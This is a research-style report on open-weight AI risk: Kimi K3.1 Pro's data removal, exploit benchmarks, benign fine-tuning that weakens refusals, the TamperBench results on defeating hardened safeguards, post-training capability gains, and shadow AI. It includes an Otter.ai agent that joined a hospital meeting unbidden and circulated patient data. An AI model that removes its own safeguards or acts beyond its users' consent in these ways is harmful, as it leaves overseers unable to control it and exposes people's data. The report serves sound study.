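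### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing data

Developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, so the best time to limit a dangerous ability is before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. The company noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

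Moonshot then compared the released model with a version it had trained without the cuts. Each model was given a program with a recently disclosed flaw, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The targets included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, with its usual protections switched on. Within three attempts, the uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

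The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of its gains since K3. The most likely reason is that finding and exploiting flaws requires the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining a coding model. Data removal may work better for a skill that depends on specialised facts. Moonshot ran the test itself, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the company did not publish the uncut version. However, Moonshot is unlikely to have chosen the figures to flatter itself, because they show such a small effect.

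Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability. It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying the model was weaker at hacking than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. It added that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The inquiry began in April, when the committees started writing to companies (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

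The companies used these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, according to Smalley's summary of the findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

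Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Regulators often track a product through its sales, and here there are none, so the spread of these models is harder to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) adds that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Its customers may then use a Chinese model without knowing it.

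The chairs compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is fair on dependence, since DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. It is weaker on danger, because Alibaba can't read Airbnb's conversations or switch off a model on Airbnb's servers. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. If Beijing restricted foreign access to new models, as it has reportedly considered, American companies would lose future versions but keep the ones they have.

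The chairs' more serious worry is that a model may have learned behaviour in training that ordinary tests miss. Part of their evidence is classified, so outsiders can't easily judge the risk, and three companies are a small sample of the American economy. Their 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. They also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. They object to who makes the models, but accept that companies have good reasons for wanting open weights.

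### The case for openness

Price competition is the most visible of those reasons. Once several companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, and closed developers have to justify their higher prices with better models, which they have done so far. Interconnects describes a market in which open models make a task cheap soon after they can do it, while the best closed models are increasingly used for more valuable tasks.

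Open models also serve people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone. The model works without a signal, which a closed model on a remote server could not do.

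A company that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data there and keep using the version it has tested. For a hospital or a bank, this privacy and independence can outweigh a lag of several months behind the best closed models. Open weights also let outside researchers examine and alter a model directly, without relying on its developer's account of it.

Published weights alone do not provide all of this. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Researchers trying to explain why one of these models behaves as it does can study the model but not what went into it. A company that relies on free models also has limited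 independence, because it needs somebody to keep paying for new ones, and later versions may have stricter licences.

### What open models add for attackers

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to weigh these benefits against misuse. Almost any capable tool can help a criminal, so they ask about marginal risk, the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do without it. An analyst names a specific threat, then assesses how large it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add and how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, including studies of cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence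 to show whether or not open models add risk.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Security teams had designed this software to test their own networks, but attackers had adopted it. In South Korea, intruders breached several large banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a testing tool of this kind with a DeepSeek model.

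The same findings also give sceptics some support. The centre stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. It also mentioned resellers, which means that some attackers use closed models through stolen or disguised accounts, and a ban on open weights would not stop them. Attacks that use AI could also rise without an increase in total attacks, since some criminals may only have changed tools. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November officials were still saying they had not seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws AI was uncovering.

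However, AI can add marginal risk even if every technique is old. If it makes each attempt cheaper, criminals can make more attempts and go after victims who used to be too small to bother with. The centre found that AI had increased the speed, scale and persistence of attacks. Developers often publish a security fix in their source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, turned such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but they also have to get the fix onto everybody's machine before an attacker turns it into an exploit.

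Marginal risk also depends on which models a release is compared with. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the exploit tasks, more than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so on that test K3.1 Pro added nothing to what attackers could already download. The next developer can make the same argument by pointing to K3.1 Pro. Each release may then seem to add little risk, while together they add a great deal. In June, the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average. A month later, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and completed the network once.

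A fairer comparison is between open-weight models as a group and a world without them. Without open weights, attackers could still use resold accounts on closed models, but these cost money and the developer can close them. Attackers who wanted their own model would have to steal or train one, and with $1 million they would wait about five years to match today's best. Published weights cut that wait to months. On the 2026 evidence, open-weight models do add to the risk of cyberattacks, mainly through price and volume, but a single release adds much only when it is clearly better at hacking than every earlier open-weight model, as Kimi K3 was in July.

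The evidence doesn't apply to biological weapons, the other danger that Kapoor and colleagues examined. Software companies can respond to a new exploit with an update. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour the attacker for much longer, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

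## How changes made after release alter a model's risks

Moonshot measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights, so its figures apply to the model as released. A customer who fine-tunes the model or connects it to new software has a system that Moonshot never tested. Customers who adapt a closed model through an API also create versions that its developer never tested. Williams and colleagues write that such changes can raise risk by weakening a model's safeguards or by making the model more capable. Either can happen by accident. For example, a firm may improve a model's programming skills for legitimate reasons and also make it better at writing malware.

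### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that further training can undo some of that work, even when the new data are harmless. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that got the worst grade.

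| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that learning to be as helpful as possible may conflict with learning to refuse. Mixing examples of good refusals into the Alpaca data helped only somewhat, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was still about 20 per cent.

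Those models are long out of date, but researchers have found the same effect in newer ones. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of safety in Japanese medical conversations, compared two medical models with the general-purpose Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the version with 8 billion parameters and further, from 6.40 to 4.85, for the one with 32 billion. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six safety measures, including how it handled contradictory information and how fairly it treated different demographic groups. A test that only measures refusals would miss these failures of clinical judgment.

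*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of three models that take speech as input, reports the largest rise. In the worst case, fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to 87 per cent. The researchers had selected those recordings for their effect, so an ordinary customer should expect a smaller rise.

It is hard to predict how much fine-tuning will reduce a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Harmfulness scores differed even between versions trained with the same data and settings but a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. A company that tests one version and then retrains it on the same data can't assume that the result still holds. The finding is also a reason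 for some caution about small before-and-after differences in other studies.

### When fine-tuning makes a model safer

Specialised training can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Safety improved consistently in the UltraMedical family and got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards a model for following instructions, which may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests unless the developer deliberately preserves its refusals.

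*PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a way to make a model safer by training it on written safety policies. The researchers applied it to a small Qwen model in medicine, law and finance. The medical version became safer and scored 57.3 per cent on a test of medical knowledge, close to the original model's 58.9 per cent. Conventional fine-tuning lowered the original model's score to 46 per cent.

*FinGuard* (2026) is weaker evidence because it tests a detector that flags improper conversations. After training on financial rules, the detector's general safety scores rose slightly, from 79.2 to 81.0 for users' requests and from 79.6 to 82.4 for models' answers. But these scores measure how well it recognises unsafe text, and a model can recognise a dangerous request and still answer it.

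These results suggest that the developer's aim matters more than the subject. But many developers of specialised models evidently have not aimed at safety. In *TRIDENT*, Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models against professional codes of ethics in medicine, law and finance. The strong general-purpose models met basic expectations, while the specialised ones often failed. The models also differed in quality, so fine-tuning may explain only part of the gap.

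### Safeguards built to survive modification

Upstream developers can't make their customers protect a model's refusals, so researchers have tried to build refusals that survive any modification. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of modification, some harmless and some hostile, with up to 40 settings for each combination of model and modification. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully harmful). A modification counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that agrees to everything but no longer works properly is of little use to a criminal.

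Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one modification, including five that researchers had hardened. TAR, the best of the five defences, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model answered only about 18 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none of the defences both withstood modification and kept the model useful.

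These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging settings. Against a much weaker attack, one tuned defence cut the harmfulness of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Defences like this may still be useful against accidents. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

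Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a model has little of it to share even if someone removes its refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that this works best for removing a whole field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and poorly for shaping general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. They leave open whether it could separate harmful hacking from useful security work, and Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that it mostly can't. Even in biology, the protection may not last. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

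A developer can also modify its own model as an attacker would and measure how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found that the modified versions stayed below its high-capability thresholds. The report still lists the real-world effectiveness of open-weight safeguards as a key gap in the evidence. A test like OpenAI's is more informative than a count of refusals, because its result doesn't depend on the model still refusing after modification. But it covers only the modifications the developer thought of, and nobody can recall published weights if someone later finds a more dangerous one.

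### How much ability a change can add

A downstream developer can make a model more capable by fine-tuning it or by adding scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, memory or a sequence of steps. These improvements are hard to compare, because ten more points on a maths test may not be as big an advance as ten more on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues convert the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

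Suppose a model trained with *C* operations scores *p* on a test without the improvement and *p\** with it. The researchers estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach *p\**. The gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on this test as much as training with five times the compute would.

Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, so they could often calculate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times.

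| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffolding (LATS) | Over 10 on one coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
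| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science texts | About 5 in science | About 10% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the post-training techniques it reviewed improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost about $50 million, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Both shares are far below one third of the original training compute, the point at which EU guidelines generally start to treat whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one.

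A gain of 20 on one test means that a model does as well on that test as one trained with 20 times the compute, not that it is as good overall. A calculator mainly improves a model's arithmetic, while extra training tends to improve almost everything. Davidson and colleagues don't have high confidence in any single estimate, and they don't know how far the gains from different techniques add up.

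Upstream developers have since built many of these techniques into their models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which draws on early models such as OpenAI's o1, estimates that training models to reason at length before answering brought a gain of about 10 on maths and science tests. Customers now receive that gain with the model, so they can add less themselves.

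*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested how scaffolding, the software around a model, affects its performance. Models built machine-learning programs for tasks with a leaderboard of human entries, and only the scaffolding varied while the model, hardware and time limit stayed the same. Letting a model run its own code and read the errors, instead of only writing the code, made by far the biggest difference. More elaborate search methods and teams of agents brought no significant further gain. The share of attempts that earned a medal fell from 55.7 to 45.2 per cent when a model was encouraged to delegate work to helper agents, though the margins of error overlap. An elaborate scaffold came out ahead only with the smaller Gemma 4 31B, and that lead was also within the margin of error.

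Scaffolding may matter more on tasks where a model has little experience. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that scaffolds raised the scores of OpenAI's Codex agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The scaffolds that scored higher also cost more to run, so part of the improvement may come from using more computing power.

A customer can sometimes make a model more capable without changing it, by buying more computing. The AI Security Institute let agents process ten million tokens per task instead of one million, and their success rate on software tasks rose by about 25 per cent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…*. The extra tokens made no difference on a medical test. Where extra tokens do help, a tester with a small budget can miss abilities that a well-funded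 user will find. This problem is probably growing, because newer models gained more than older ones.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If a model trained with *T* operations would be dangerous, and later improvements could be equivalent to multiplying training compute by *g*, precautions should begin at *T/g* operations. With a *g* of 10, that is a tenth of the compute. Choosing *g* is difficult because it varies by task and depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet. If the developer sets it too high, the precautions will burden many harmless models.

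### What upstream and downstream developers cannot see

The developer of a loan-scoring system can set aside some past loans and check the system's predictions against them. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such natural test. Its developer can measure broad abilities, such as reasoning, but these are often a poor guide to how well the model will do a particular job. The developer also can't test changes that customers have not yet made. According to Williams and colleagues, the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

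A downstream developer knows what it needs the model to do but has limited knowledge of the model itself. It can't inspect the weights if it fine-tunes through an API. Downloading the weights lets it examine and test the model more thoroughly, but it rarely gets the training data or a full record of how the upstream developer trained the model to refuse requests. Many firms also start from a model that somebody else has already modified. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how these firms must choose whether to use the model, block it or try to repair it, with only a partial account of what earlier developers did.

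In an experiment in *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors to make a clinical assistant. Its score on a test of medical knowledge hardly changed, falling from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent. But the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent, and it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

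Suppose a software company had made this assistant for a chain of clinics. The upstream developer tested the original model, found it refused most harmful requests and published the result. It couldn't test the assistant because it didn't know about it. The company tested medical knowledge, since the clinics were paying for that, and found almost no change. The clinics checked the company's accuracy figures and its handling of patient data. Although each organisation checked the part it was responsible for, none of them repeated the refusal test on the model patients would use.

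The company could have avoided this cheaply, because the refusal tests are public. Three years after Qi and colleagues published their results, a specialist AI firm has little excuse for skipping these tests. A small medical software company may never have heard of the problem, though, and could take the published 87 per cent as a reason not to run them. General tests also reveal little about how a model handles the requests that matter most in a clinic, such as a patient asking for a dangerous dose.

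If the company did find the weakness, it could repair it, but it would need to do so carefully. In *SafeTune*, one repair took about three seconds and raised refusals to 72 per cent, and the repaired model scored 50 per cent on medical knowledge. In a separate run, the same method at full strength cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and medical knowledge to 20.7 per cent. A company that did not retest its assistant after the repair could have made it more dangerous and less useful.

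### Harm traced to modified models

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm caused by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". They suggested that it is hard to prove that a modification caused harm, and that journalists reporting on the misuse of an AI system tend not to ask whether anyone had modified the underlying model.

That description no longer fits deliberate misuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Some of their evidence dates from 2024, so this harm was already occurring when Williams and colleagues were writing. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards, although the existence of such a model doesn't prove that it has hurt anyone.

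Changes to the software around a model have also led to harm. A Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court blamed the developers and not the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the obscene material. The South Korean bank breaches may be another case, but it is unclear how much the attacker's testing tool added to what the DeepSeek model could do alone.

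Almost all the evidence on safeguards that weaken by accident still comes from laboratory tests. The harm may be rare, since most people who use a clinical assistant never ask it how to make drugs. It would also be hard to spot, because a clinic that discovered a dangerous answer would see it as a chatbot's mistake and have no reason to suspect that the original model would have refused.

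## How AI use escapes an organisation's oversight

Staff in offices, hospitals and town halls often start using AI that their organisation never bought, without the knowledge of anyone responsible for data or security. This is usually called shadow AI. It is a form of shadow IT, which covers any hardware or software that staff use without the IT department's formal approval.

Most employees who use AI without approval mean no harm. Frequent users report spending less time searching and writing since they started using AI at work (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). An employee who has to summarise a long report before lunch is unlikely to wait for a committee to approve the tool.

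### How AI gets in without a decision

The simplest way for AI use to escape oversight is through a personal account. An employee opens a free chatbot in a browser and pastes in a letter or a spreadsheet. The network can record the visit if the employee uses an office computer, but the organisation has no record if they use their own phone. The Dutch data protection authority has received more reports of data breaches involving chatbots used at work, often on employees' own initiative, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*.

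AI also arrives inside software that the organisation already owns. Government bodies told researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, that their existing suppliers are "now suddenly offering AI functionality" (*Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI*). No employee has broken a rule in this case, because the organisation had already approved the software. A review that starts with a purchase doesn't start again when an update adds AI features. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists these built-in features, along with consumer tools and personal accounts, among the things that make AI use harder to see and audit.

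Downloaded models leave even less trace. Programs such as Ollama run an open-weight model on the employee's own laptop, so the requests never cross the network. That makes a leak less likely, but if a loan officer uses such a model to assess applicants, the bank's network logs will not show it.

Agents connected to work email, files or code are the newest kind of AI use that can escape oversight. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) point out that a working agent can be a script of a few dozen lines. It has no installer, so it won't appear on a list of installed products. They cite a security vendor's data from nearly 10,000 software developers' set-ups, which showed that 50.8 per cent of the developers had at least one MCP server (a small program that gives an agent access to a tool or data source). Developers adopt such tools early, so the figure for other office staff is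 probably much lower.

### What the surveys measure

In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG questioned about 48,000 people worldwide in the largest recent survey, one of the few run by a university. Canale and Soulis report that 44 per cent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing when they used it.

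Most other figures come from companies with something to sell. Lenovo, which supplies computers to businesses, surveyed staff at large firms (HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). The password-manager company 1Password surveyed knowledge workers (Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*). BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft, surveyed British and American employees (IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026)). The security news site Cybernews surveyed employed Americans (reported by MarketingProfs), and HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers a poll run on the survey platform Pollfish.

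| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, December 2025 to January 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff at organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20–33% |
| 1Password, 2025 | 5,200 knowledge workers | Using unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | About 48,000 people worldwide | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% |
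| BlackFog, January 2026 | 2,000 UK and US staff at organisations with over 500 people | Using AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | 59% |
| Pollfish, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Using AI tools they found themselves | 76% |

The figures vary partly because the surveys asked different questions. Employees can break a policy only if their employer has one, but a tool can be "unapproved" simply because nobody has considered it. The Pollfish question is the broadest, since many employers are happy for staff to find their own tools. In that poll, 52 per cent said their employer supplied either no AI tools or only free public ones.

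The rest comes from who answers, and Gallup's figures are a useful check. The polling company recruits its panel by random sampling and weights employees' answers to match the US adult population. In August 2026, 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week, and 16 per cent daily, according to Gallup's page of running results, *Artificial Intelligence*. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports similar results from another nationally representative survey. In May 2026, 45.2 per cent of employed adults under 65 used generative AI for work, and its use took up 6.3 per cent of all working hours.

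The higher estimates of shadow AI look too high for the workforce as a whole. In August 2025, Gallup found that 45 per cent of US employees used any AI at work, approved or not (Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*). In the same month, Cybernews found 59 per cent using unapproved AI. These figures cannot both be right for American workers in general. In BlackFog's survey, 86 per cent of respondents used AI for work every week, nearly three times Gallup's share for weekly use. The Cybernews and BlackFog surveys probably reached people who work at computers all day and like new software. Their results are therefore a fair guide to AI use in a head office, but a poor one for employers such as bus companies, where most staff do other kinds of work.

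Gallup tracks how often people use AI but not whether their employer approved the tool, so it can't supply a better estimate of unapproved use. The Lenovo and 1Password figures, at a fifth to a third, are at least compatible with the existing estimate. Many employees may not know whether the tools they use are approved, since only 26 per cent told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI.

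Colleagues often know about shadow AI, even when the people who keep the register do not. In the Cybernews survey, 57 per cent said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* adds that 93 per cent of the executives and senior managers in the sample used such tools themselves.

### The leak at Eindhoven

The Dutch city of Eindhoven analysed a 30-day sample of its network traffic and found that staff had uploaded many files containing personal data of residents and colleagues to public AI websites, according to Lintermans in *Privacy and LLMs*. The city reported a data leak to the national regulator on 23 October 2025. It then limited staff to Microsoft's Copilot inside the city's own computing environment and tightened its monitoring.

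Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience. The extent of the damage is unclear, and a 30-day sample doesn't cover what staff had uploaded in the months before.

Other organisations have been much slower to discover leaks, or at least to disclose them. In March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows of information about people who had applied for help after the 2022 floods. The authority disclosed this more than six months later, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* gives the final count of people affected as 2,031.

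IBM's 2025 study, which Canale and Soulis cite, found that one in five organisations that had suffered a breach had one involving shadow AI. Those with a lot of shadow AI paid $670,000 more per breach on average. AI may not account for all of the extra cost, since organisations that lose track of their chatbots probably have other gaps in oversight.

### The note-taker at the hospital meeting

On 23 September 2024, doctors at a hospital in Ontario held an online meeting to discuss patients with liver disease. An AI transcription tool called Otter.ai joined and recorded the meeting. The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023.

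In September 2024, a physician installed Otter.ai on a personal device and gave it access to a personal calendar. The organiser of a hospital meeting had never removed the physician from the invitation, which had gone to a private email address against hospital policy. The tool found the link in the calendar and joined the meeting. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa treats the tool as an AI agent because it attended a meeting that its owner did not.

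The hospital found out because Otter.ai emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the 65 people on the invitation list. The transcript covered seven patients, including their diagnoses and treatment. If Otter.ai had sent its notes only to the account holder, the hospital might never have known.

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes the restrictions the hospital introduced. The hospital told staff to remove Otter.ai and similar tools from any device with access to hospital accounts, and used a firewall to block the tools for anyone on site. In a new policy, it told staff to check the list of participants before a meeting and remove any unapproved bot. It also asked the physician to have Otter.ai delete the recording, but got no reply.

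The firewall would not have prevented this breach, because the physician no longer worked there and the tool ran on a personal device. The commissioner's office made a more useful recommendation, which was to use a "lobby" for every online meeting about patients so that the host has to admit each participant by hand. It also told the hospital to audit how it removes people who leave, and to request the deletion from Otter.ai directly.

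### Why agents make oversight harder

A chatbot can leak what an employee pastes into it, and an agent can also retrieve information on its own. Reed and colleagues write that the user sets the goal and the agent decides how to reach it, which may include calling on other AI systems or making payments. They argue that checking the results afterwards no longer works as a way to manage risk, because the agent has already acted.

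An AI agent usually works with its user's permissions. If an employee can read the customer database and send email, the agent can too, and the systems involved can't easily distinguish its actions from the employee's. The employee consents once, when connecting the account. An agent that takes one action a minute will then take over 10,000 in a week under that one consent, and it can do so without breaking any access rule.

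OpenAI's Dots make this possible for people who have never written a script. It launched these personal agents in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them on 2 December to anyone paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a prompt, through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Suppose a sales manager connects a work mailbox so that a Dot can handle travel bookings. The Dot can then also read the price lists, complaints and a colleague's sick note in that mailbox, even though the manager approved it only as a travel assistant.

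Agents can also leave things behind. One that tidies a spreadsheet every Monday may write a script to do it, and the script stays on the laptop after everyone has forgotten about it. Canale and Soulis model how this could build up. Let *X* be the number of unapproved scripts and tools in a given month and *A* the number of staff with unapproved agents, each of whom adds *ρ* tools a month. A share *δ* of the tools disappears each month, because the organisation removes them or people abandon them. A share *φ* of the tools are agents themselves, and each of those makes *σ* new ones. The next month's number is then

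*X′* = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*)*X* + *ρA*.

If *σφ*, the rate at which existing tools generate new ones, is smaller than the removal rate *δ*, the total number of tools levels off. Otherwise it grows exponentially, however few people the organisation employs. With *δ* at 5 per cent and *σφ* at 10 per cent, the total would grow by 5 per cent a month and double in about 14 months, even if staff added no tools themselves. Raising *δ* to 15 per cent would stop the exponential growth, but in the paper's example the total would still settle at ten tools per employee, ten times the level without agents.

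These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, and it may well be near zero in most offices today, since few people's scripts write further scripts. There is more reason to worry about *ρ*, because an employee who could never have built a tool can now ask an AI for one.

### Taking stock and offering an alternative

An organisation that wants to regain control normally begins with an inventory of what AI is in use, who uses it and what data it touches. Staff can declare their tools, purchasing records show subscriptions, and software can search laptops for the rest. The organisation can decide what to do about a tool only once it has identified it. A study of 27 shadow systems, which Canale and Soulis cite, found that organisations phased them out, replaced them or kept them under proper management.

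Agents are hard to find because they behave much like ordinary software. A program that installs software updates, for example, contacts an outside service and runs commands on the laptop, just as an agent does. Canale and Soulis built a detector that checks which service a program contacts as well as how it behaves. They tested it five times on 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads. Two simpler rules based only on behaviour raised a false alarm for every harmless workload designed to mimic an agent. The new detector raised none for these, and in most runs it found every agent.

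In a test by the tool's own makers on one computer, the detector found an agent that worked on and off in only about one scan in three. Repeated scans improve the odds. If each hourly scan is an independent chance, eight scans would all miss such an agent about 4 per cent of the time. The detector could entirely miss an agent that runs once for a few seconds. It would also miss one on a private phone, or one that runs entirely in its provider's cloud and so leaves nothing on the laptop to find.

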